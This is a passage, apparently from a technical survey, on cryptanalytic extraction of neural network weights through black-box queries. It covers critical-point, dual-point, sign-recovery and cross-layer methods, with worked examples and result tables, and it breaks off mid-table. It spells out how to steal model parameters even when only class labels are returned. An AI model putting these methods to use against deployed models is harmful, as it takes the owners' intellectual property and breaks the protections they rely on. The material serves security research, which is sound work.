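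Liu and colleagues then returned to the $3072\text{-}256^{(8)}\text{-}10$ network on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues had tested the wiggle. Some of its neurons switch so rarely that collecting 200 critical points for each would have taken too many queries, so they used a total budget of a million points instead. The wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, in layers five, seven and eight, but combining it with the equations eliminated these errors. In one layer the combined method relied on a vote with a confidence of only 0.56, where 0.5 is an even split, so it may still make errors on other networks. As in the earlier experiment, the attacker received the signatures and all preceding layers.

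### Weights an attack can miss

Some weights never affect the output on the inputs an attacker cares about, so it would be misleading to count not recovering them as a failure. Liu and colleagues call a weight effective on a region of inputs if some input in the region activates both neurons that the weight connects. Their region was a box in which every input coordinate lies between −1,000 and 1,000, chosen to be large so that most neurons would switch between active and inactive somewhere inside it. Still, around 100 weights in each network were not effective, more than the 64 weights between two neighbouring eight-neuron layers.

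The effective weights that an attack misses are either query-intensive or unreachable. A weight shows up only at critical points of the later neuron where the earlier neuron is active. The weight is query-intensive if such points exist but the search did not find one, and unreachable if there are none.

Even a network with a single input $x$ can have an unreachable weight. Let two neurons output $h_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(x - 2, 0)$, and let a neuron in the next layer have the value $h_1 + h_2 - 1$. This value is zero only at $x = 1$, where $h_2$ is inactive, so the attacker learns nothing there about the weight from $h_2$. The network's outputs do reveal the weight, because $h_2$ becomes active above $x = 2$ and the weight affects how the slope changes at that point. The attack misses it because it recovers a neuron's incoming weights only at that neuron's own critical points.

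More queries therefore help recover query-intensive weights but not unreachable ones. When Liu and colleagues attacked each layer of the $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network separately, doubling the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 reduced the number of missing query-intensive weights from 11 to 5, but all 8 unreachable weights remained missing. In a $784\text{-}16^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network, which had no unreachable weights, the number of missing weights fell from 25 to 7.

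Missing weights also differ in how much they matter. Liu and colleagues measure their effect by coverage, the share of the region on which no missing weight affects the output. They estimate it by running many random inputs through the target and counting those whose output does not depend on any missing weight. Unlike an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ score, which also reflects rounding, coverage depends only on the missing weights. In the experiment just described, coverage rose from 74.1% to only 74.8% in the narrower network, but from 71.4% to 79.5% in the wider one.

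### What the complete attack recovered

Running on a desktop processor, the attack succeeded from start to finish on two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on the MNIST handwritten digits. The error in the table is relative to the target's output and holds on 74% of the box for the CIFAR-10 network and 75% for the MNIST network.

| | $3072\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}10$ (CIFAR-10) | $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ (MNIST) |
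|---|---|---|
| Effective weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% |
| Coverage | 73.47% | 74.82% |
| Largest relative error | $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Queries for signatures | $2^{29.42}$ | $2^{27.44}$ |
| Queries for signs | $2^{27.68}$ | $2^{26.77}$ |
| Time for signatures | 19 h 18 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Time for signs | 13 min | 4 min |

An attack can recover 99.7% of the effective weights and still cover only three quarters of the inputs, because most of the weights are in the layer that is easiest to recover. In the digit network, 6,272 of the 6,728 weights connect the input to the first hidden layer. The attack recovered all the effective weights in the first four layers. In each of layers five to eight, it recovered between 85% and 93% of the effective weights, missing about 20 in total.

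A single missing weight in these layers can affect a large share of inputs. In the digit network's seventh layer, one unreachable weight was effective on 11% of the box. In the CIFAR-10 network, coverage of the fourth layer fell to 75%, mainly because of one weight that was effective on 23% of the box. That weight belonged to a neuron that seldom switches because it is active on 98% of inputs. More queries or a slightly smaller box would probably have recovered much of the lost coverage. The missing weights also tend to affect the same inputs. If the gaps in the digit network's layers had been independent, coverage would have been about 59% instead of 75%.

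These percentages measure coverage of a box that extends to 1,000 in every direction. Networks usually receive pixel values scaled to a narrow range near zero, so ordinary images fill a negligible part of the box. The share of images on which a copy is right may therefore be higher or lower than its coverage of the box.

Extracting the digit network takes about 300 million queries, or 44,000 per weight. The 2020 attack needed about 30 per weight for a 784-128-1 network with 15 times as many weights. The extra queries come from depth, since the attacker has to collect thousands of critical points for each layer and then discard many of them.

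The attack failed on a wider network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer ($784\text{-}16^{(8)}\text{-}1$). It stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those too imprecisely to find their signs. When Liu and colleagues attacked each layer using the true weights of all earlier layers, they recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Accumulated error in the earlier layers therefore explains most of the failure, and Liu and colleagues name rounding as the main limit on the end-to-end attack. With the true earlier weights, the fourth layer took 40 minutes, compared with 36 hours for Foerster and colleagues.

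The attack already included several steps to limit numerical errors. In one recovered second layer, the neurons' unknown scale factors ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, and such differences magnify small errors when the attacker solves for the next layer's weights. Rescaling the equations so that all their entries lie between −1 and 1 made the third layer's partial signatures about ten times more precise. It also raised the share of critical points that the attack could assign to a group from 88.9% to 96.2%. When refining weights, the attack also leaves out critical points where the slope barely changes, because a small error in the slope there shifts the computed position a long way.

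Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, reduce the queries needed for the first two layers by identifying a critical point's layer before computing its signature. They search along three parallel lines in one plane. The plane cuts a first-layer neuron's flat surface in a straight line, so that neuron's three critical points line up, while those of a deeper neuron need not. For the second layer, they search where all first-layer neurons are active, since second-layer surfaces don't bend there. On a $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network, signature recovery took 3.2% as many queries as the best earlier methods for the first layer and 0.1% as many for the second. These layers accounted for less than a quarter of the signature queries in Liu and colleagues' attack on the same architecture, so the whole attack would need only somewhat fewer queries. The method does not extend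 the attack to deeper networks.

Several of these problems also arise when the oracle returns only class labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with false groups and unreachable weights in that setting. Tang and colleagues combine a system of equations with statistical votes to find signs in the same setting.

### Using all the outputs at once

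If rounding is the main limit, better measurements at each critical point should help. Attacks since 2020 have usually measured slopes on one output, even when the oracle returns ten. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) use every output.

Their method compares the Jacobians, the matrices of slopes with one row per output and one column per input, on the two sides of a critical surface. Suppose a first-layer neuron has incoming weights $(2, -1)$ and affects two outputs with weights 3 and −1. When it switches on, the Jacobian changes by

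$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is a multiple of the neuron's incoming weights, so each output provides a separate measurement of the neuron's signature. Rounding makes these measurements differ slightly. A singular value decomposition combines them into a single estimate by finding the closest matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector, which gives more influence to the outputs that change most. The extra measurements require no additional queries. The decomposition can also reveal that two neurons have switched instead of one, because no single vector then fits all the rows.

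Abad and colleagues tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, with either random weights or weights trained on digit images. With 64-bit numbers, every method they tried recovered the direction of the weights almost exactly. With 32-bit numbers, combining the outputs reduced the error in that direction about 13-fold for random weights and 18-fold for trained ones, compared with reading a single row of the same matrix. Combining the outputs took 1,570 queries per neuron after finding the critical point, compared with about 6,200 for their version of the 2020 method. For a trained neuron with its weight vector normalised to length 1, the largest error in any weight or bias was typically $8 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $4 \times 10^{-3}$ for the 2020 method.

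They also tried measuring slopes over much longer steps to reduce the effect of rounding errors. With 64-bit numbers, this reduced the typical error from about $10^{-10}$ to a few times $10^{-15}$ and required about 55,000 queries per neuron. With 32-bit numbers, it made the estimates worse. The attacker has to check that a long step stays within one linear region, and rounding hides the small changes that would show a crossing. About half of the steps that passed the check had crossed a boundary.

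Extraction failed on trained networks with 16-bit numbers. Only about 1% of attempted crossings were usable, and even the best estimates typically pointed almost 50 degrees away from the true weights.

If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, each column of $\Delta$ is a multiple of the neuron's outgoing weights, here $(3, -1)$. Abad and colleagues explain why an attacker cannot yet use this to recover layers backwards from the output and meet the forward attack in the middle. Going backwards, the attacker doesn't know the values that enter the last layer, so in general cannot determine that layer's biases or the signs of its columns. In a deep network, there is also no sure way to tell whether a column comes from the last hidden layer or an earlier one.

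They did not run a complete attack or test deeper networks. Liu and colleagues' digit networks have only one output each, so combining outputs could not have helped there, but their CIFAR-10 network has ten.

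## Extracting weights from class labels alone

Returning only the winning label hides the changes in slope that raw-output attacks depend on. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that the papers on four raw-output attacks, including the 2020 attack and the neuron wiggle, all described hiding the scores as a defence. Chen and colleagues then recovered the weights of networks with up to four hidden neurons from labels alone. Soon after, another attack made it possible, at least in principle, to extract networks with hundreds of neurons. Both attacks use the shape of the boundary between two classes.

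### What the labels still reveal

The logits of two classes are equal on the boundary between them. A network that separates only two classes often has a single output $f$, and its label depends on whether $f$ is positive, so the boundary is the set of inputs where $f = 0$. Within a linear region, $f(x) = \Gamma x + \beta$, so the boundary there is flat and perpendicular to $\Gamma$. With more than two classes, the difference between the two largest logits replaces $f$.

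A network with three inputs and three hidden neurons is enough to show how both attacks work. The neurons have the values

$$p = x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + 1, \qquad q = x_1, \qquad r = x_2$$

before the ReLU, and the output is

$$f = \max(p, 0) + \max(q, 0) + \max(r, 0) - 1.$$

The attacker sees only whether $f$ is positive. Since $f$ is negative at $(0, -1, 2)$ and positive at $(1.5, -1, 2)$, the boundary crosses the segment between them. The attacker repeatedly halves the segment, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and locates the boundary point $(1, -1, 2)$ to within $10^{-14}$ in about 47 queries.

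Further searches nearby give the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Suppose the attacker has found the boundary point $(0.95, -1, -0.1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are active. The attacker moves 0.01 along $x_1$, which leaves the boundary, and then searches along each of the other inputs for the way back. Along $x_2$ the boundary is at a distance of $-0.01$, and along $x_3$ at 0.02. Because the boundary is flat here,

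$$0.01\,\Gamma_1 - 0.01\,\Gamma_2 = 0, \qquad 0.01\,\Gamma_1 + 0.02\,\Gamma_3 = 0.$$

So $\Gamma$ is a multiple of $(2, 2, -1)$, the gradient of $p + q$. The labels on the two sides determine which way it points, but its length remains unknown. With $d$ inputs, finding each normal takes $d - 1$ such searches.

Class labels don't fully determine a network's logits, however many queries the attacker makes. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* points out that multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same affine function to each, changes no labels. Chen and colleagues therefore count a copy $\hat f$ of a single-output network $f$ as functionally equivalent if $\hat f = c f$ for some constant $c > 0$.

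### Solving for the weights from n + 1 activation patterns

Chen and colleagues collect many boundary points and measure the normal at each. Every normal is a multiple of the matrix $\Gamma$ for some activation pattern, and certain patterns isolate one neuron.

If only one neuron in the first hidden layer is active, every change in the output passes through that neuron, so the normal to the decision boundary is a multiple of its incoming weights. To isolate a neuron in a deeper layer, the attacker needs a boundary point where it is the only active neuron in its layer and every neuron in the previous layer is active. The normal is then a multiple of $wC$, where $w$ contains the neuron's weights and $C$ is the product of the weight matrices already recovered. This gives one linear equation per input coordinate, and the attacker can solve for $w$ if the previous layer is no wider than the input.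 A network with $n$ hidden neurons requires $n$ such activation patterns, plus one in which the last hidden layer is fully active, to recover the output weights.

In the example, $n + 1 = 4$:

| Active neurons | Boundary point | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $(-1, -1, -3)$ | $(1, 2, -1)$ |
| $q$ | $(1, -1, 2)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| $r$ | $(-1, 1, 3)$ | $(0, 1, 0)$ |
| $p$, $q$ and $r$ | $(0.1, 0.1, 0.5)$ | $(2, 3, -1)$ |

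The first three normals are the neurons' weight vectors. The fourth is their sum, so the three outgoing weights are equal, and the attacker can set them to 1. Since $f = 0$ at all four points, the biases satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
b_p + b &= 0, & 1 + b_q + b &= 0,\\
1 + b_r + b &= 0, & b_p + b_q + b_r + b &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $b_p = 1$, $b_q = b_r = 0$ and $b = -1$, which completes the copy.

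Determining the signs takes only one guess per hidden layer. When only one neuron in a layer is active, with output $h$, $f = gh + B$. $B$ is the same for every neuron in the layer as long as the later layers keep the same activation pattern. On the boundary, $gh + B = 0$ and $h > 0$, so $g$ has the opposite sign to $B$ for every neuron.

With one hidden layer, $g$ is the neuron's outgoing weight and $B$ is the output bias, so this argument also requires each neuron's outgoing weight to have the opposite sign to the output bias. Otherwise, the boundary never enters the region where that neuron alone is active. The two-neuron network used to explain the 2020 attack fails this condition. When only its first neuron is active, the network's output is above 0.5, so the label never changes there. If the signs were random, only one in $2^n$ networks with $n$ hidden neurons would satisfy the condition.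 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns they need may not occur, and leave the problem to later work.

### Many parameters, few neurons

The attacker does not know which normal belongs to which pattern, so has to try the possibilities. The boundary in the example has seven flat pieces, one for every pattern except the one with no active neuron. Choosing three pieces for the neurons and one for the output layer gives $35 \times 4 = 140$ assignments, and the sign guess doubles this to 280 candidate networks. The attacker discards candidates that cannot reproduce the measured normals or that contradict the sign guess, then keeps the one whose labels most often match the target's on random inputs.

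A network with $n$ neurons can have almost $2^n$ activation patterns, from which the attacker has to pick $n + 1$. Chen and colleagues put the computation at about

$$n \times 2^{n^2 + n + k}$$

for $k$ hidden layers. For ten neurons in one hidden layer, this is about $2.6 \times 10^{34}$. The number of queries is also exponential in $n$, because the attacker collects some multiple of $2^n$ boundary points to make it likely that all the necessary patterns turn up. But it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, since each extra input adds one coordinate to every normal.

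The attack can therefore handle networks with a great many parameters and hardly any neurons. The largest targets had about $10^5$ parameters, and each extraction took at most several hours on one processor core. One of them, a 25120-4-1 network, has $25{,}120 \times 4 = 100{,}480$ weights between its inputs and just four hidden neurons. Results for some of the targets were:

| Network | Weights | Parameters | Queries | Largest parameter error |
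|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25120-4-1 | random | 100,489 | $2^{26.67}$ | $2^{-23.19}$ |
| 50240-2-1 | random | 100,485 | $2^{26.31}$ | $2^{-22.67}$ |
| 1024-2-2-1 | random | 2,059 | $2^{22.49}$ | $2^{-20.38}$ |
| 784-2-1 | trained on digits 0 and 1 | 1,573 | $2^{20.32}$ | $2^{-22.81}$ |
| 784-2-1 | trained on digits 6 and 7 | 1,573 | $2^{20.32}$ | $2^{-12.91}$ |
| 3072-2-1 | trained on ships and trucks | 6,149 | $2^{22.29}$ | $2^{-13.02}$ |

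No trained target had more than two hidden neurons. On a 2048-4-1 network, tightening the precision of the binary searches from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-14}$ reduced the largest parameter error from $2^{-10.44}$ to $2^{-17.75}$ and took only about 14% more queries.

### Finding neurons where the boundary bends

At the 2025 EUROCRYPT conference, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented an attack that does not need to guess activation patterns. The boundary is flat within each linear region, so it can bend only where a neuron switches. An input at such a bend lies both on the boundary and on the neuron's critical surface. They call it a dual point, and they find dual points as follows:

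1. Take two random inputs with different labels and search between them for a boundary point.
2. Step away in a random direction and find the boundary again. The two boundary points give a direction to follow.
3. Move in that direction until the boundary departs from the straight line. The place where it departs is the dual point.
4. Find the boundary again just past the bend, and measure the normal on both sides.

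In the example, the attacker can start at $(1, -1, 2)$ and lower $x_3$. The boundary stays at $x_1 = 1$ until $x_3$ reaches zero. At $x_3 = -0.1$, the inputs with $x_1 = 0.999$ and $x_1 = 1.001$ have the same label, so the boundary has moved, and a search finds it at $x_1 = 0.95$. The bend is at $(1, -1, 0)$, where $p = 0$ and the boundary's normal changes from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(2, 2, -1)$.

As in the raw-output attacks, the gradient of $f$ changes at the bend by a multiple of the neuron's incoming weights $w$. Subtracting the two gradients would give this multiple, but the attacker knows only their directions, not their lengths. This shows only that $w$ lies in the plane spanned by the two normals. A second dual point of the same neuron gives a second plane, and $w$ must lie in both.

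The boundary also bends at $(-1, 1, 2)$, where its normal changes from $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 3, -1)$. A vector in both planes satisfies

$$s\,(1, 0, 0) + t\,(2, 2, -1) = s'\,(0, 1, 0) + t'\,(1, 3, -1).$$

The third coordinate requires $t = t'$. Setting both to 1 gives $s = s' = -1$, and both sides equal $(1, 2, -1)$, the weights of $p$. The neuron's value is zero at $(1, -1, 0)$, so its bias is 1.

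Geometrically, the dual points around the first bend form a line, like the crease in a folded sheet of paper. The critical plane of $p$ contains this crease but could be at any angle around it, and a second crease fixes the angle. With $d$ inputs, a crease has $d - 2$ dimensions and the critical hyperplane has $d - 1$, so a single dual point reveals all but one of the hyperplane's dimensions.

A neuron that does not affect the shape of the boundary produces no bends in it, so the attack cannot find its weights. Carlini and colleagues expect this to be rare in normally trained networks.

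### Sorting dual points by neuron

The attacker still has to work out which dual points belong to the same neuron. In three dimensions, two planes through the origin always share a line, so any two dual points produce a candidate for $w$, which the attacker checks by comparing the biases it requires at the two points. At $(-1, 1, 2)$ the vector $(1, 2, -1)$ again requires a bias of 1, so the two points are consistent. The boundary also bends at $(0, 1, 5)$, where $q$ switches and the normal changes from $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 0)$. Combining this point with $(1, -1, 0)$ gives the candidate $(1, 0, 0)$, which would need a bias of 0 at $(0, 1, 5)$ and $-1$ at $(1, -1, 0)$, so these two points belong to different neurons.

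With hundreds of inputs the test is more powerful, because two unrelated planes almost never have any direction in common. Carlini and colleagues link every consistent pair of dual points and look for groups in which every point is linked to every other. They found that rounding errors make roughly one pair in a million match by mistake. These false matches rarely link a stray point to a whole group, and an additional test on triples of points removed all of them. Dual points of deeper neurons mostly stay unlinked at first, because those neurons' critical surfaces are not flat.

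After recovering one layer, the attacker uses it to map the remaining dual points to the input of the next. If $\delta$ is a small move along the crease, the target neuron's value stays at zero, so its incoming weights satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Gamma\delta) = 0,$$

where $\Gamma$ now covers only the recovered layers. As in the raw-output attacks, weights from inactive neurons are missing, so the attacker has to combine several dual points. If each neuron of the previous layer were active half the time, the number of points needed would grow only with the logarithm of that layer's width. But trained networks contain neurons that are almost never active, and these can raise the number enormously.

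### Signs from distances

The neuron wiggle finds signs by comparing the sizes of two output changes, which can't be measured from labels alone. The 2025 attack instead starts at a dual point and compares how far the attacker can walk along the boundary in each direction before the boundary bends again. On the active side, the target neuron's output changes during the walk, so the values of later neurons tend to change faster, and one of them tends to reach zero sooner. Suppose a later neuron equals 6 at the dual point and loses 3 per unit of distance on the active side but 2 on the inactive side. The boundary then bends after 2 units on the active side and 3 on the inactive side. Each dual point contributes one vote that the side with the shorter distance is the active one.

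The attacker looks only for bends caused by layers after the target layer. The critical surfaces of all neurons up to the target layer are already known, so at a bend caused by one of these neurons, the attacker measures the new normal and keeps walking. If the target is the last hidden layer, no ReLUs follow it, and the walk ends where the boundary meets the region of a third class.

Like the wiggle, the test works only on average. Carlini and colleagues measured the speeds directly in a network trained on CIFAR-10. In the second hidden layer, later neurons changed faster on the active side in 96% of cases on average, and in 64% for the hardest neuron. The figures for the third layer were 82% and 59%. In the first hidden layer, the attacker can move one neuron without moving the others. Nothing in later layers then changes on the inactive side, so every vote is correct.

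### The output layer

The output layer has no ReLU and therefore no dual points, so the 2025 attack does not recover it. Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, added a method for recovering it and kept the total complexity polynomial. They also gave faster methods for layers narrower than the one before, and tested their methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

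It is easy to see why labels contain enough information for this step. An attacker who knows all the hidden layers can compute the output $h$ of the last one at any input. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the output weights and bias of class $i$, every boundary point between classes 1 and 2 satisfies

$$(a_1 - a_2) \cdot h + (b_1 - b_2) = 0.$$

Enough boundary points determine the differences up to a common factor. When three classes all border one another, their differences must also satisfy $(a_1 - a_2) + (a_2 - a_3) = a_1 - a_3$, which normally fixes their relative scales.

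### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a $3072\text{-}256^{(3)}\text{-}64\text{-}10$ network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. It classified 52% of test images correctly. Chen and colleagues' exponential search would have been hopeless here. The experiment tested the parts of the attack separately, and several parts received information that a real attacker would not have:

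| Step | Result | Help or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring normals | Included in signature recovery | Computed from the true weights, without label queries |
| Grouping dual points | Checked separately | Left out of the running time |
| Recovering signatures | About 16 hours, usually at least 18 correct bits per weight | All earlier layers known exactly |
| Recovering signs | All 832 correct, in an estimated 8.5 hours | Dual points and normals given |
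| Output layer (650 parameters) | Not part of the attack | |

Both times are for a 256-core computer, plus graphics processors for the signatures. Comparing a million dual points in pairs would have added weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) have since addressed this bottleneck in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*.

The first layer, which contains 84% of the parameters, needed only a few thousand dual points. Later layers needed up to millions because some neurons were almost dead. To recover the signs, the attack examined 100 dual points per neuron in the first layer and an average of about 880 to 1,280 per neuron in the others. Thirteen neurons in the second and third layers had confidence below 75% after the first run and needed a new set of points.

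Carlini and colleagues counted dual points but gave no total number of queries. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which did use only labels, allows a rough estimate. It took $2^{32.31}$ queries to collect 20,000 dual points from a network with 784 inputs, or about 266,000 queries per point. Most of these queries presumably went into finding the normals, which takes a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. By that scaling, a network with 3,072 inputs would take about a million queries per dual point, and a million dual points would take about $10^{12}$ queries.

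The sign test is particularly hard with labels alone. In the experiment, the program detected bends by reading the neurons' internal values. An attacker who sees only labels has to distinguish a real bend from an error in the measured normal, and then measure a new normal right after each bend, where the old piece of the boundary is still very close. The attacker may have to repeat this at a thousand dual points for a single neuron.

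An updated version of the 2025 work includes a complete attack from labels alone, on a network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. The network was untrained; its designers gave it orthogonal weights and adjusted the biases so that each hidden neuron was active on about half of the sampled inputs. These choices make it fairly easy to find dual points where all earlier neurons are active. From such a point, a walk on the inactive side leaves the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches, so a single bend from a later layer can determine the neuron's sign. Trained networks lack this structure. The first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks followed in 2026 and used a different sign test. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that the 2025 attack remains polynomial in practice.

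## Whether label-only attacks stay polynomial in deep networks

The 2025 label-only attack needs at least two dual points for every neuron it recovers. Carlini and colleagues called it polynomial, assuming that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find these points. Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo dispute that assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (CRYPTO 2026). Their objection concerns ordinary trained networks, not the specially built ones in the worst-case hardness proofs.

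### Neurons that almost never switch

A search for dual points starts from two random inputs with different labels. If a neuron is active on a share $p$ of random inputs, the chance that it is active on exactly one of the two is $2p(1-p)$, which is one in two for $p = 0.5$ but about one in 500 for $p = 0.999$. Ito and colleagues collected a million dual points and found that, in the tenth layer of trained networks, each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that switches a thousand times less often therefore takes about a thousand times as many queries.

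Let $q_\ell$ be the probability of the rarest neuron state in layer $\ell$. The work needed to recover that neuron grows like $1/q_\ell$. If $q_\ell$ is multiplied by a constant $r < 1$ with each layer, the work grows like $r^{-\ell}$, which is exponential in depth. With $r = 1/2$, going ten layers deeper would multiply the work by about a thousand.

To test this, they trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, five on handwritten digits and five on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In each layer, they recorded the lowest activation probability and the lowest inactivation probability of any neuron. Both fell roughly exponentially with depth.

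This is an observed trend, not a lower bound on every possible attack. The probabilities are for normally distributed random inputs, and an attacker who steers the search towards a rare neuron might need fewer queries. For a fixed number of layers, a factor exponential in depth is a constant, though possibly a very large one.

### What one missing neuron does

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is almost never active, because it almost never affects the output. But the attacker can't ignore a neuron that is almost always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, because it passes its value on at nearly every input. The difficulty is that the attacker can't find a persistent neuron's dual points.

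A small example shows the damage. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be outputs of layers already recovered, so neither is ever negative. The next layer has two neurons with outputs

$$a = \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0), \qquad p = \max(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1,\, 0).$$

The second is always at least 1, so it has no critical points. A neuron in the following layer has the value

$$n = 3a - 2p + 7.$$

Suppose the attacker has recovered $a$ but not $p$, and has found three points where $n = 0$. These are $(0.5, 1)$, $(0.1, 1.2)$ and $(2, 1)$, where $a$ is 0, 0 and 1 respectively. If the attacker leaves out $p$ and looks for a weight $w$ and bias $b$ with $wa + b = 0$ at all three points, the only solution is $w = b = 0$.

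In a wide layer, the equations usually have an approximate solution, but it is wrong. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer of trained networks and tried to recover neurons in the tenth. The error fell at first as they added dual points, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, with $1 - \cos\theta$ falling as about $d^{-1.12}$ for digits and $d^{-1.51}$ for clothing, where $d$ is the width and $\theta$ is the angle between the recovered and true signatures. Doubling the width would therefore reduce the angle by only a third to two fifths, and the attacker can't choose the width.

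### Cross-layer extraction

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers a persistent neuron from the critical surfaces of neurons in the next layer. In the example, the ReLU of $p$ never changes anything, so one can write

$$n = 3a - 2x_1 - 4x_2 + 5.$$

The attacker therefore looks for a vector $(u, v_1, v_2)$ whose product with $(a, x_1, x_2)$ is the same at all three points. Subtracting the first point from the other two gives

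$$-0.4v_1 + 0.2v_2 = 0, \qquad u + 1.5v_1 = 0.$$

The solution is $(-1.5, 1, 2)$, up to a factor. Its last two entries are the signature of $p$. The attacker can't recover the sign of $p$, or its bias, which appears only in the combined constant 5. Neither matters while $p$ stays active, because the copy passes $x_1 + 2x_2$ on without a ReLU and puts the combined bias in the next layer.

With several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer reveals one linear combination of their weights. From enough of these combinations, the attacker learns the space the weights span and can use any basis of it.

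Sorting the dual points becomes harder, though. The usual test checks whether the directions from two dual points leave some direction uncovered. Here that is always so, even for unrelated points, because the attacker lists $a$ alongside the values from which $a$ is computed. Ito and colleagues instead look for a vector $v$ whose product with these values stays constant along the creases but varies when the input moves in other directions. If the matrix $M$ collects the effects of all small input changes and $L$ only those along the creases, they maximise

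$$\frac{v^\top M v}{v^\top L v},$$

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem. In tests on digit classifiers, three dual points were enough to tell genuine groups from groups with one wrong member at widths 128 and 256, and four were enough at width 64. Finding the first such group can mean searching all triples, which takes $O(n^3)$ time for $n$ dual points. A thousand points already form 166 million triples. The attacker can then extend a confirmed group one point at a time.

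The main test used networks of width 64, 128 and 256, with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, respectively. It used 6, 6 and 15 combinations collected from the fifth layer. Their rank matched the number of persistent neurons each time, and the recovered space was within an angle of about $10^{-8}$ of the true one. The experiments counted dual points, not queries, so they do not measure how many queries the method saves. The experiments also tested a much shallower layer than those where the shortage of dual points is worst.

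The copy can be wrong whenever a supposedly persistent neuron switches off or a supposedly dead one switches on. If there are $m$ such neurons, and each is in its unexpected state on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the copy is right on at least a fraction $1 - m\varepsilon$ of inputs. For 20 neurons and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, that is 99.998%. The guarantee applies only to the input distribution used to measure $\varepsilon$, since photographs, for example, might switch neurons that random noise does not.

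A neuron that happens to be active at every collected dual point is also a problem, because its weights get mixed into those of the persistent neurons. Ito and colleagues also stress that their attack and the 2025 attack both assume exact dual points, whereas in practice measurement errors accumulate with depth.

Cross-layer extraction therefore avoids the exponential search but produces only an approximate copy. An attacker who wants an exact copy still has to find the rare inputs on which persistent neurons switch off.

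### Sorting dual points faster

The attacker also has to sort the dual points by neuron. With $n$ dual points, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs to compare. For each pair, the 2025 attack takes the directions along both creases, as they appear at the input of the target layer, and stacks them into a matrix. If the layer has $d$ inputs, the matrix has about $2d$ rows and $d$ columns. Computing its rank by singular value decomposition takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, so comparing all the pairs takes $O(n^2 d^3)$.

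In their 2026 algebraic attack, Chen and colleagues compare the normals on either side of each crease instead of the directions along it. Because a neuron's weights lie in the plane spanned by the two normals at each of its dual points, two dual points of the same neuron give four linearly dependent normals. Checking the rank of four vectors takes about $d$ operations. For layers after the first, the attacker must also solve a linear system to convert the normals to the target layer's input space. This still takes about $d^3$ operations, but once per point instead of once per pair. The total falls to $O(nd^3 + n^2d)$ in the worst case, and to $O(nd^3)$ on average if the points are spread evenly over the neurons.

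A second, even faster method subtracts from one normal its component along the other and uses the remainder as an approximate signature. In a high-dimensional space, random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the remainder points almost in the direction of the target's weights. The attacker can then use one inner product to check whether two dual points match. The attacker doesn't know which normal belongs to the active side, so they try both. For random weights, the expected value of $1 - |\cos\varphi|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the approximate and true signatures, is at most $1/d$.

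The method would fail on the three-input network from the previous section. The two dual points of its neuron $p$ give the approximate signatures $(0, 2, -1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$, which are 72 degrees apart.

Chen and colleagues timed all three methods on the first layer of the $3072\text{-}256^{(3)}\text{-}64\text{-}10$ architecture from the 2025 experiment:

| Dual points | 2025 method | Four normals | Approximate signatures |
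|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.8 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 2,000 | 847 hours (estimated) | 4.4 minutes | 68 seconds |

At 200 points, the measured speed-up from approximate signatures is about 59,000-fold. That figure depends on how the older method was implemented, and here it took 2.3 seconds per pair. Carlini and colleagues expected a million dual points to take weeks, which implies more than 100,000 pairs per second. Some of the difference is because their computer had 256 cores and most of those points would have been in deeper layers, with much shorter vectors.

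The approximate signatures are unreliable when two dual points share few active neurons in the previous layer. With fewer than ten in common, only 20% of the matches in the third layer and 26% in the fourth were correct, so Chen and colleagues excluded such pairs. On a narrower $64\text{-}64^{(4)}\text{-}10$ digit classifier, they used the four-normals check for the second and third layers. They recovered signatures there from labels alone, except that they supplied the true weights of all earlier layers:

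| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
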